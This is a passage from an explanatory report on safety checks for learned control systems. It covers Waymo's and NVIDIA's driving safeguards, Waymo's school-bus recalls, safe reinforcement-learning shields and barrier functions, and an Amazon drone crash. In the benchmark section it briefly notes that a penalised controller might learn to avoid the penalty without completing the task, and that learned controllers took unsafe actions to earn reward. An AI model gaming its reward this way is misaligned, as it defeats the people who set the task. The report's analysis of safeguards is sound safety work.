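The requirements for a check depend on whether a person is supervising the car. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation in levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Uber was developing a driverless system, but in Tempe its safety still depended on a person, as at Level 2.

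Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses driving software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which calls it "Level 2++". The industry added the plus signs, and they do not change who is responsible. Waymo and NVIDIA both use learned models to drive and say that something else checks them.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a generative model that proposes trajectories (paths and speeds the car might follow) and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

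The layer is a shield in the sense used for the cart, but Waymo calls it AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned check may detect more dangers than a short formula can, but it is harder to verify, and somebody has to find out how often it is wrong.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is, because the two posts do not specify whether it has its own perception. Waymo's foundation model, the large network behind its driving software, produces a list of objects, predictions of what they will do, trajectories for the car and "signals for trajectory validation". If the check relies on the same list of objects as the planner, neither will account for a pedestrian missing from that list. The posts also leave out the rules, the safety margins, the rate of interventions and what the car does after a rejection, which might be to brake,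 take another trajectory or pull over.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's design resembles the Simplex architecture more closely. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained it in a speech at CES in January 2026 (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*). An end-to-end model called Alpamayo goes directly from camera images to control of the car. Huang said that nobody could know it was perfectly safe without driving it forever, so NVIDIA runs a second, conventional driving software stack in parallel. This classical stack took six or seven years to build, and engineers can trace its decisions. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it has high confidence that the situation is manageable, and otherwise hands over to the classical stack.

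Switching based on confidence is risky because a learned model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence or how it ensures that the handover happens early enough for the classical stack to handle the situation.

NVIDIA's safety programme, Halos, covers chips, software, testing and an inspection laboratory for its partners' products. In a description reproduced by Self Driving Cars 360, NVIDIA says its guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. Ali Kani, head of NVIDIA's automotive business, told S&P Global Mobility in *Q&A with NVIDIA* that the software contains tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors and make the system ignore unreliable results. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* promises "independent safety checks" for Alpamayo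 but does not list their rules.

| | Waymo robotaxi | Mercedes-Benz CLA |
|---|---|---|
| Who copes if the system fails | The car | The human driver |
| What triggers the safeguard | A trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision | Low confidence in handling the situation |
| Rules made public | Categories only | Names of some functions |
| Fallback | Not specified | The classical stack, supervised by the driver |
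| Who arbitrates | The validation layer | The policy and safety evaluator |

The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment programme. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* explains that the relevant categories assess functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping. A high score is good evidence that those functions work, but it provides little evidence about whether the evaluator switches stacks at the right moment in city traffic.

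Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA plan to use the same pair of stacks in a Level 4 version of the S-Class, according to eeNews Europe. Updating the CLA's software won't be enough for that car. Kani told Quartz that Level 4 requires more computing power and redundant sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A Level 4 car also has to be able to stop safely without relying on a driver.

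### The case for end-to-end driving

Developers of end-to-end systems base their case on the variety of traffic. Huang argues that no company can collect every situation that might occur in every country, but that a model able to reason can break an unfamiliar situation down into familiar parts. In its safety report, NVIDIA says that a single model avoids overcomplicated chains of separate components for detection, prediction and planning. The Tempe crash supports this criticism. Uber's engineers had written one rule that objects in a lane usually travel along it, and another that discarded an object's tracking history whenever the system reclassified it. Each rule was defensible, but together they kept the system from correctly predicting the path of a woman walking across the road.

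Waymo agrees with part of the argument. It wrote in an August 2026 post that many small modules became unmaintainable "spaghetti" and that larger models let data determine what matters, "rather than brittle human priors". But Waymo rejects using a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He said that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot simply try again after an error.

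In its post, Waymo also describes gradually developing a driver-assistance system into a driverless one as a "false summit", because a human supervisor handles situations that the car would otherwise have to face. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's long head start. That advantage is a reason to want data from Waymo, but the argument about supervision is sound, because miles with an attentive driver test the car and the driver together.

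The harder objection to a separate check is that it may rely on the same faulty perception as the planner. Even a perfect trajectory checker in Uber's car, if it used the planner's predictions, would have approved the plan 2.5 seconds before the impact, the last point in the table at which the car could have stopped, because the system predicted that the bicycle would stay in the next lane. Thirumalai similarly argues for using cameras, radar and lidar together, because AI can do little about something it cannot detect.

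A checker can still catch a bad plan based on good perception. It can also catch some perception errors if it has different sensors or software, as Volvo's emergency braking would have had. NVIDIA's classical stack does its own perception, which is an advantage over a checker that only receives the planner's list of objects, though the same weather can mislead both stacks.

### A rule about school buses

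American traffic law has a simple rule for school buses: when a stopped bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and remain stopped. This rule is a safety property, and a monitor could enforce it by blocking every command to start moving.

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation the next month. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by early December. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

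Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The two rules did not conflict until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the release, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations from police or other authorities and no collisions.

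As in Tempe, a feature meant to prevent a nuisance had weakened a protection. An update introduced the fault, as with the flaws in the Qantas algorithm and Airbus's L104 software. Waymo says its validation layer checks trajectories against traffic laws, but the layer did not stop the cars, and the recall report does not mention it. Perhaps the layer did not yet contain this rule, or perhaps it gave priority to the same exception as the planner.

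Waymo installed a correction in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, and it refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service at school times. A suspension would have made the violation unreachable during those hours, but it would also have prevented all trips.

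On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a loading school bus in Austin, for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the rule is evidently hard to enforce on people too. The car was right to stop, but the procedure let one mistaken answer override that decision. A safer design would let the assistant tell a car to keep waiting, but would require stronger evidence, such as a retracted stop arm, before the car moved.

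Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests that later changes worked better.

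Two other recalls concern dangers that are just as easy to describe. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA (2026) also reported a June recall of 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo had no finished remedy for either fault at first, so it restricted where the cars could drive. Keeping a car off a road doesn't require judging how deep the water is, but passengers lose the use of that road even in dry weather.

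### What crash statistics leave open

Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that two independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. These figures are strong evidence about the whole service, including the model, the validation layer, the maps, the remote assistants and Waymo's choice of roads. They do not isolate the validation layer's contribution.

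Suppose two fleets each have one serious crash per million miles. In that distance, the first fleet's planner proposes two dangerous trajectories and its check misses one of them. The second fleet's planner proposes a thousand, and its check also misses one. If a bug disables the check in both fleets, the first has two crashes per million miles and the second has a thousand.

Crash statistics also miss violations that don't cause a crash. The school bus fault caused no collisions, so it did not raise the crash rate. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles by NHTSA's figures, or more than a million miles per citation. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a more useful measure, because most of those miles were nowhere near one, but the recall report does not give that figure.

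A crash count can reveal little about a safeguard, as Uber's record before Tempe shows. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. The record gave no sign of the suppressed braking, which mattered only if the software recognised a danger late and the operator was not watching.

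To measure the validation layer itself, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how many of those rejections were unnecessary, and how many dangerous trajectories it lets through. Waymo could run the same situations with the layer on and off in its closed-loop simulator, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. This would show how many crashes the layer prevents, at least in simulated traffic.

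## Learned controllers: removing unsafe actions or correcting them

Waymo and NVIDIA disclose little about the safeguards around their learned driving systems. University researchers have published much more about safeguards for smaller machines, including algorithms and test results. Most of these machines' controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error search for reward used to train the switching network described in the section on fighter jets.

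Penalizing a learned controller for dangerous actions can teach it safety, but the controller needs accidents to learn from and may still fail in situations that never came up in training. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that each family of learned control provides. For reinforcement learning without a model of the machine, they list "none intrinsic", so a guarantee has to come from something that restricts what the controller can do.

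### Masks, replacements and projections

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort these restrictions into three kinds:

- An action mask removes the unsafe actions before the controller chooses.
- Replacement lets the controller choose and then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a backup controller.
- Projection swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one.

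Replacement and projection are shields because they act on a choice the controller has already made. A shield that uses projection is a safety filter. All three methods must test whether an action is certain to keep the machine inside a control invariant set.

Suppose a cart near a wall has five possible commands, and the two that accelerate it are unsafe. The first row of the table gives the probability that the learned controller picks each command, and the other rows give the probability that the cart carries it out.

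| | Accelerate hard | Accelerate gently | Coast | Brake gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 35% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Replacement with a random safe command | 0 | 0 | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Replacement with full braking | 0 | 0 | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 80% | 12% | 8% |

The mask divides each remaining probability by their total of 40%, which preserves the controller's relative preferences among the safe commands. Projection replaces every unsafe choice with coasting, the safe command nearest to acceleration. The cart is equally safe in all four cases, but the controller's experience differs. Under projection it learns a lot about coasting and little about braking, while random replacement makes it try all the safe commands.

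A mask is easy to apply to a short list of commands, because a program can test each one, but harder when the command can be any number in a range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first mask for such ranges, which shrinks the full range to fit inside the safe part. It works only if the safe range has the same centre as the full one. If the cart's acceleration can be anything from −4 to 4 m/s² and everything up to 1 is safe, the mask keeps only −1 to 1, so it also removes hard braking, which was safe.

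### A benchmark with a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, a drone that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained controllers with five common learning algorithms, running each ten times. Each run on the drone task lasted 200,000 steps. Every method used the same control invariant set, so none benefited from a looser definition of safety.

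The next table gives average scores for the trained drone controllers. Scores closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3 are widely used learning algorithms, and the discrete version of PPO chooses from a fixed list of commands.

| Learning algorithm | No safeguard | Mask | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
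| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

With any of the three safeguards, the drone never left the safe set, even during training. Without one, the continuous PPO and TD3 controllers had violation rates of about 95% in the final tests, although discrete PPO had no violations. The safeguards also raised the scores of the two controllers that failed without them, partly because the task was to hover, which a drone outside the safe set cannot do well. A safeguard would be more likely to lower the score of a robot rewarded for moving fast.

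Replacement scored best on average across the five algorithms, but projection came first for continuous PPO and masking for TD3.

Projection changed 47% of the continuous PPO controller's actions and 26% of TD3's, compared with 23% and 12% for random replacement. Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range. This often leaves the drone with few safe actions at the next step, so another correction soon follows. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection with no solution, and the software then needed an earlier solution or a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have one of the mathematical tools described below.

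### What the controller learns from a correction

After a correction, the learning algorithm can record either the action the controller proposed or the one the machine executed. This choice greatly affects some algorithms. With discrete PPO and random replacement, recording the proposed action gave a score of −0.13, and the shield intervened in 2% of steps. Recording the executed action gave −0.42, and the shield intervened in 82%. The random replacements violated PPO's assumption that its data come from the controller's own current choices.

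Another option is to record the proposed action and subtract some reward for each correction. This worked best on average. With discrete PPO and projection, it reduced the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.24. It did not help TD3 with random replacement, whose score fell from −0.19 to −0.21. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other tasks a controller might learn to avoid the penalty without completing the task.

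These results come from two simple balancing tasks, so they are weak evidence about which method suits a robot arm or a car. They do show that a safeguard affects what a controller learns as well as what it does, and that engineers have to choose the safeguard and the controller together.

### Computing a shield as a game

For a machine with a limited number of states and commands, a computer can find the largest control invariant set by treating control as a game. In each turn the controller picks a command, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that the command allows. The computer proceeds as follows:

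1. Start with all the states that are not unsafe in themselves.
2. Delete every state that has no command certain to keep the machine among the remaining states.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In one example, a cart moves along a track of cells. Its state is the number of free cells ahead (0 to 5) and its speed (0 to 3 cells per turn). Each turn, the controller can raise or lower the speed by one or leave it unchanged, and the cart then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. The environment can make a moving cart slide one extra cell. The cart crashes if it moves more cells than are free. The table shows the round in which the computer deletes each of the 24 states.

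| Speed | 0 free | 1 free | 2 free | 3 free | 4 free | 5 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | round 1 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | safe |

At speed 2 with one free cell, the cart can slow to speed 1 but may slide and cover two cells, so the computer deletes this state in round 1. At speed 3 with three free cells, the cart can slow to speed 2 and will cover at most three cells, so this state remains after round 1. But slowing leaves the cart at speed 2 with at most one free cell, and the computer deleted those states in round 1. It therefore deletes the speed 3 state in round 2. Round 3 changes nothing, and 17 states remain.

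The shield is the list of commands that are certain to keep the cart within these 17 states. At speed 2 with five free cells, the cart may slow down or keep its speed, but not accelerate. With four free cells, it must slow down. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) explain in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a shield computed this way interferes as little as possible, because it blocks a command only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

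The guarantee depends on the rule about sliding. If the real cart can slide two cells, a cart at speed 2 with two free cells may obey the shield, slow to speed 1 and still crash. One remedy is to compare the machine's actual movements with the model while the machine runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that combines this check with a mask for cruise control. Fulton and Platzer's method can start with several candidate models, and its proof holds as long as at least one of them is correct throughout.

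The main obstacle is the number of states. The drone in the benchmark has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and the rate of change of each. With 100 cells per variable, the grid has 100⁶ = 10¹² states, and storing one byte for each would take a terabyte. Krasowski and colleagues report that a related grid method for continuous motion becomes infeasible beyond four variables. For their own drone, they described the safe set by its boundaries, which requires no grid. But their tests required the boundaries in a form that also takes too much computation as the number of variables grows.

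### Limits on acceleration and jerk

A car can avoid every obstacle and still injure its passengers by braking or turning too violently. Cano and colleagues compute shields that also limit speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and further rates of change. Their model records only positions, and the shield works out the rest from past ones. If sₜ is the position at turn t, the acceleration is

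sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

Suppose the limit is 1 in either direction, and the car has just moved from cell 0 to cell 3. Its next position s must satisfy −1 ≤ s − 6 + 0 ≤ 1, so it may move to cell 5, 6 or 7. To enforce this, the shield has to store the car's current and previous positions.

To enforce a limit on jerk, a shield must store three past positions, and a limit on the k-th rate of change requires k. Cano and colleagues prove that fewer are not always enough. In their proof, the controller receives one of two signals from the environment, passes through k − 1 identical cells, and must then repeat the signal. If it stores only the last k − 1 positions, it no longer has a record of the signal when it must repeat it.

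Keeping track of earlier positions makes the game much larger. A grid of 541 by 121 cells has 65,461 positions but more than four billion pairs of positions. Cano and colleagues therefore apply the limits one at a time, starting with the wall and then adding speed, acceleration and so on. At each stage they discard the histories that an earlier limit ruled out. On this grid, with limits on four rates of change, their method finished in 24 seconds on a laptop, while two methods that handled all the limits together had not finished after a minute. In a variant with a higher top speed and looser limits, the early stages discarded nothing, and none of the methods finished.

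### Control barrier functions

A grid divides continuous motion into steps, whereas a control barrier function deals with it directly. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the boundary, but it must do so more and more slowly as h shrinks. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which would force the machine to move away from the boundary.)

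Take a robot that faces a wall 2 m away and can drive towards it at up to 2 m/s. The controller sets the speed u directly. If h is the distance d to the wall, then ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αd. The filter chooses the permitted speed that is closest to the speed u_p proposed by the controller:

minimise (u − u_p)² subject to u ≤ αd and 0 ≤ u ≤ 2

The solution is the smaller of u_p and αd. With α = 1 per second, the filter works like this:

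| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted speed | Speed if the controller asks for 2 m/s | Speed if it asks for 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

If the controller keeps commanding 2 m/s, the robot's distance from the wall after t seconds is 2e⁻ᵗ metres. This is 0.74 m after one second and 0.10 m after three, and in the model the robot never reaches the wall.

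The constant α determines how late the filter intervenes. With α = 4 per second, the robot can drive at full speed until it is 0.5 m from the wall, but it must then slow down at 8 m/s². The filter doesn't check whether the robot can brake this hard, because speed changes instantly in the model. A robot that brakes at only 3 m/s² would hit the wall at 1 m/s. With α = 1, the same robot is safe because it never has to brake harder than 2 m/s². An error in the measured distance also removes the guarantee. If the sensor reads 0.2 m too far and α = 1, the robot touches the wall at 0.2 m/s.

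For many machines, the minimisation is a standard problem that a computer can solve very quickly. Finding h is harder. For a cart whose motor controls acceleration, h can be d − v²/(2b), the distance minus the braking distance. Distance alone does not work because the command has no immediate effect on how fast it changes. For more complicated machines, Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort of constructing h can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Moving obstacles also make h harder to construct.

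Two barrier conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, and another robot is 0.5 m behind it and approaching at 1.5 m/s. With α = 1, the condition for the wall requires a speed of at most 0.5 m/s, while the condition for the robot behind requires at least 1 m/s. The optimisation then has no solution, so the designers must decide beforehand which condition to relax. The RSS rules for cars avoid this conflict because they never require a car to speed up.

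### Planning a way back at every step

A predictive safety filter needs less preparation. The designers only have to find a small control invariant set M, such as standing still, and the filter plans a route to it at every step. It looks for a series of commands a₀, a₁, …, a_L₋₁ that meets three conditions:

- a₀ is as close as possible to the proposed command.
- Every predicted state along the way is safe.
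- After L steps, the machine is in M.

The machine carries out only a₀, and the filter then plans again. If the filter finds no solution, the machine follows the rest of the last successful plan. The shield for robot arms and the online verification of cars in earlier sections also keep a verified stop in reserve. They accept or reject the planner's movement, while this filter looks for the nearest acceptable command.

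The number of steps in the plan limits what the machine may do. Suppose a cart brakes at 4 m/s² and the filter plans five steps of 0.1 s ahead. The cart can lose at most 2 m/s in that time. Because it must be able to stop within the plan, the filter never lets it go faster than 2 m/s, even with the wall 100 m away. Planning ten steps ahead would raise the limit to 4 m/s, but the filter would have more to calculate in each 0.1 s step. Planning during operation avoids computing a large safe set in advance, but requires more computation while the machine runs.

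The reserve plan protects the machine when the optimisation fails, provided that the model was right when the filter made the plan. A disturbance larger than the designers allowed for can invalidate the plan. Moving obstacles can too, because a place where a robot can safely stand now may be in somebody's path a few seconds later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles and keep the guarantee.

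### Learning the model during training

The methods above need a model of the machine's motion from the start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that learns the model while the controller trains. The designers supply only a simple backup controller and a small set of states that the backup controller is certain to stay in.

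Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the machine took that action and the backup controller then took over. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, so each prediction is a region of likely states. If every region avoids unsafe states and the last one lies inside the backup's safe set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

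The result is a bound on the probability of an accident. If the shield accepts a risk of one in 10,000 at each step, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%. But the bound assumes that the model estimates its uncertainty correctly, and early in training it has too little data to do so. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations during this phase. The shield is therefore least reliable when the controller is also least competent, which is a serious drawback for training on a real machine.

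By the end of training, the shield prevented all violations in ten simulated tasks. In seven of them, the shielded controllers earned at least as much reward as the other methods that had no violations. The learned controllers were still unsafe without the shield, because they still took unsafe actions to earn reward. The shield could also reduce reward. In one task with obstacles, the shielded controller earned a reward of 15.5, while a controller that broke the safety rule in every test run earned 33.4.

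The shield reduced performance most for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 measured variables. It intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot, which earned the reward for staying upright but none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller, whose verified safe set was too small. They consider finding larger safe sets for such robots an open problem.

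### Repairing a controller before deployment

Engineers can also use these calculations to correct the controller before using it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that divide all possible sensor readings into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each cell. These controllers learn in the same way as neural networks, but the finished controller is a digital circuit made of small lookup tables.

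The repair software, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. It calculates, step by step, all the states that the controller could bring about from the permitted starting states.
2. If some of them could lead to an unsafe state, it looks for a different action there.
3. If no action helps, the intervention comes too late, so it goes back one step and looks for an earlier one.
4. It combines the changes so that each cell still has a single action, and stays as close as it can to the original controller.
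5. It repeats the calculation with the changed controller.

If the set of reachable states stops growing and contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe indefinitely within the model. If the software finds no repair, it reports the result as unknown.

In a cruise control test, where a car must not hit another moving at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repair did not make them overcautious. In the smaller version of the test, the software needed about 3 seconds when it was given the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and 163 seconds when it neither had this set nor learned any of it along the way. Kresse and colleagues also trained comparable neural networks further with a safety objective, but none of the resulting controllers was safe in all the test runs, and some earned much less reward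 than before.

The calculation may be worth the effort even when a controller seems safe. In another test, a controller for a small car had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the software found a possible violation after three steps. It repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, several of which the simulated runs had almost never entered. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the runs missed, or the calculation may have been too cautious.

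A repaired controller is hard to classify as either making unsafe states unreachable or checking for them. The patch is a list of replacements like those a shield would make, but computed in advance, so there is no separate monitor while the machine runs and no optimisation that can fail at a critical moment. Within the model, the controller has no response that leads to the unsafe state. The patch still depends on the sensors, because it uses their readings to find the right cell. The proof also applies only to this version of the controller. Engineers have to repeat the calculation if they retrain the controller or if the brakes wear, whereas a shield can stay in place when the controller changes.

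So far the method works only for machines with few state variables, the same limitation that a shield on a grid has.

### Obstacles missing from the model

Like the trajectory checks for self-driving cars, these safeguards cannot react to an obstacle that the sensors or their software miss. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system also needs verification, because the proofs hold only if its errors stay within the assumed limits.

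Wrong predictions about a visible obstacle have a similar effect. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) protect a model racing car by calculating where it and its opponents could be a moment later. They assume that each opponent keeps its speed and direction until then, so the guarantee would not cover a sudden swerve.

The problem grows when a neural network supplies the predictions. Such networks, known as world models, learn from data how an environment responds to actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. If the network loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and the robot may have too little time to stop when the obstacle reappears.

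Wang and colleagues add that planners tend to choose paths that the model misjudges. Suppose the model wrongly gives the highest score to one dangerous path in a thousand. A planner that chose at random would take that path once in a thousand times, but one that chooses the highest score takes it every time it appears. The planner's choices can therefore be unsafe even when the model's average error is low. A safeguard that uses the same world model will also approve the path.

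Large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, add another difficulty. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a review of safety research on robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can misunderstand an instruction early on, carry out each step competently, and cause harm only much later. For example, a robot clearing a table might put a full glass near the edge and knock it off five minutes later. Every movement could satisfy a collision filter that has no rule about glasses near edges.

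To enforce such a rule, a shield needs a state that includes the glass, its contents and its distance from the edge, and a model of what happens when the arm touches the glass. An arm with seven joints already has 14 state variables before any objects are included. Kim and colleagues find that formal guarantees are weak for long tasks that involve contact with objects, and that most benchmarks measure whether the robot completes the task rather than whether it does so safely.

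Filters are still useful for these robots because limits on speed, force and working area do not depend on how the model chooses its movements. A filter can keep the arm below 0.25 m/s near a person whatever the instruction was. But it cannot treat a knife differently from a spoon unless another system identifies the object in the gripper, and that system will usually be learned too.

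## Drones: what happened when a constraint was removed

Most of the changes described so far added or repaired a safeguard, but two drone makers have removed one. Amazon left out the contact switches that its earlier delivery drone used to detect the ground. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced the no-fly zones for its drones in the United States with warnings.

### Motors off at 66 metres

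On the morning of 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house on the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to its landing pad. It cut power to its six propellers while still 217 ft (66 m) up. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 ft (56 m). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes 3.7 seconds and ends at 36 m/s. The crashes injured nobody. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that faulty lidar readings had indicated that the drones had landed.

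A drone normally switches off its motors as the last step of landing. Doing so in mid-air can destroy it, so the software needs a reliable way to tell whether the drone has landed.

In its record of the accident (WPR25LA063), reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The agency also told the New York Post that the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

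Accounts differ on the weather. Bloomberg describes light rain and cites NTSB documents saying the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause finding mentions neither rain nor lidar. In both accounts, the drones had a false altitude reading while Amazon was testing new software, and nothing else on board overruled it. Both drones crashed in the same way within minutes of each other, which is a risk whenever a whole fleet runs the same software.

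### Two sensors out of three

The earlier model, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal prongs under its body. The prongs were squat switches, a common part of aircraft landing gear, which the ground pushes in on landing. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. The table compares that rule with relying on the lidar alone.

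| Situation | Lidar | Switches | Two out of three | Lidar alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the pad | Landed | Both pressed | Motors off | Motors off |
| On the pad, one switch jammed open | Landed | One pressed | Motors off | Motors off |
| At 66 m, lidar wrong | Landed | Neither pressed | Keeps flying | Motors off |
| At 66 m, both switches stuck down | Flying | Both pressed | Motors off | Keeps flying |

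Suppose that the lidar falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000, and that each switch sticks down on one flight in 10,000. These rates are invented, but they show what the vote can achieve. If the faults are independent, the probability that at least two sensors are wrong on the same flight is about

2 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ + (10⁻⁴)² = 2.1 × 10⁻⁷

or one flight in 4.8 million. Amazon's drones now fly nearly 6,000 times a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. At that rate, the lidar alone would cause six false landings a day, while the vote would allow about one every two years.

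Rain can disrupt the lidar but would probably not affect the switches, because it cannot easily push in a metal prong. But the two switches are alike, so mud or ice might jam both, as ice froze two vanes on Lufthansa 1829.

A squat switch is still a check, because it only supplies a reading. Software combines the readings and cuts the power, so the drone could still lose its motors in the air. Engineers could wire the switches into the motor circuit so that no command could cut the power while the prongs were extended. But then nobody could stop the propellers of a runaway drone in flight, and a jammed switch could leave them spinning after a landing.

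### Amazon's denial

Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

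Amazon has a point, because switches are not the only possible protection. Software could reject an altitude reading that falls from 66 m to zero instantly, since no drone descends that fast. But if the MK27's vote worked as Bloomberg's source described it, a false lidar reading alone could not have shut down the motors. Kudrna's statement does not address this. The main weakness in the case against Amazon is that the description of the vote comes from one unnamed person.

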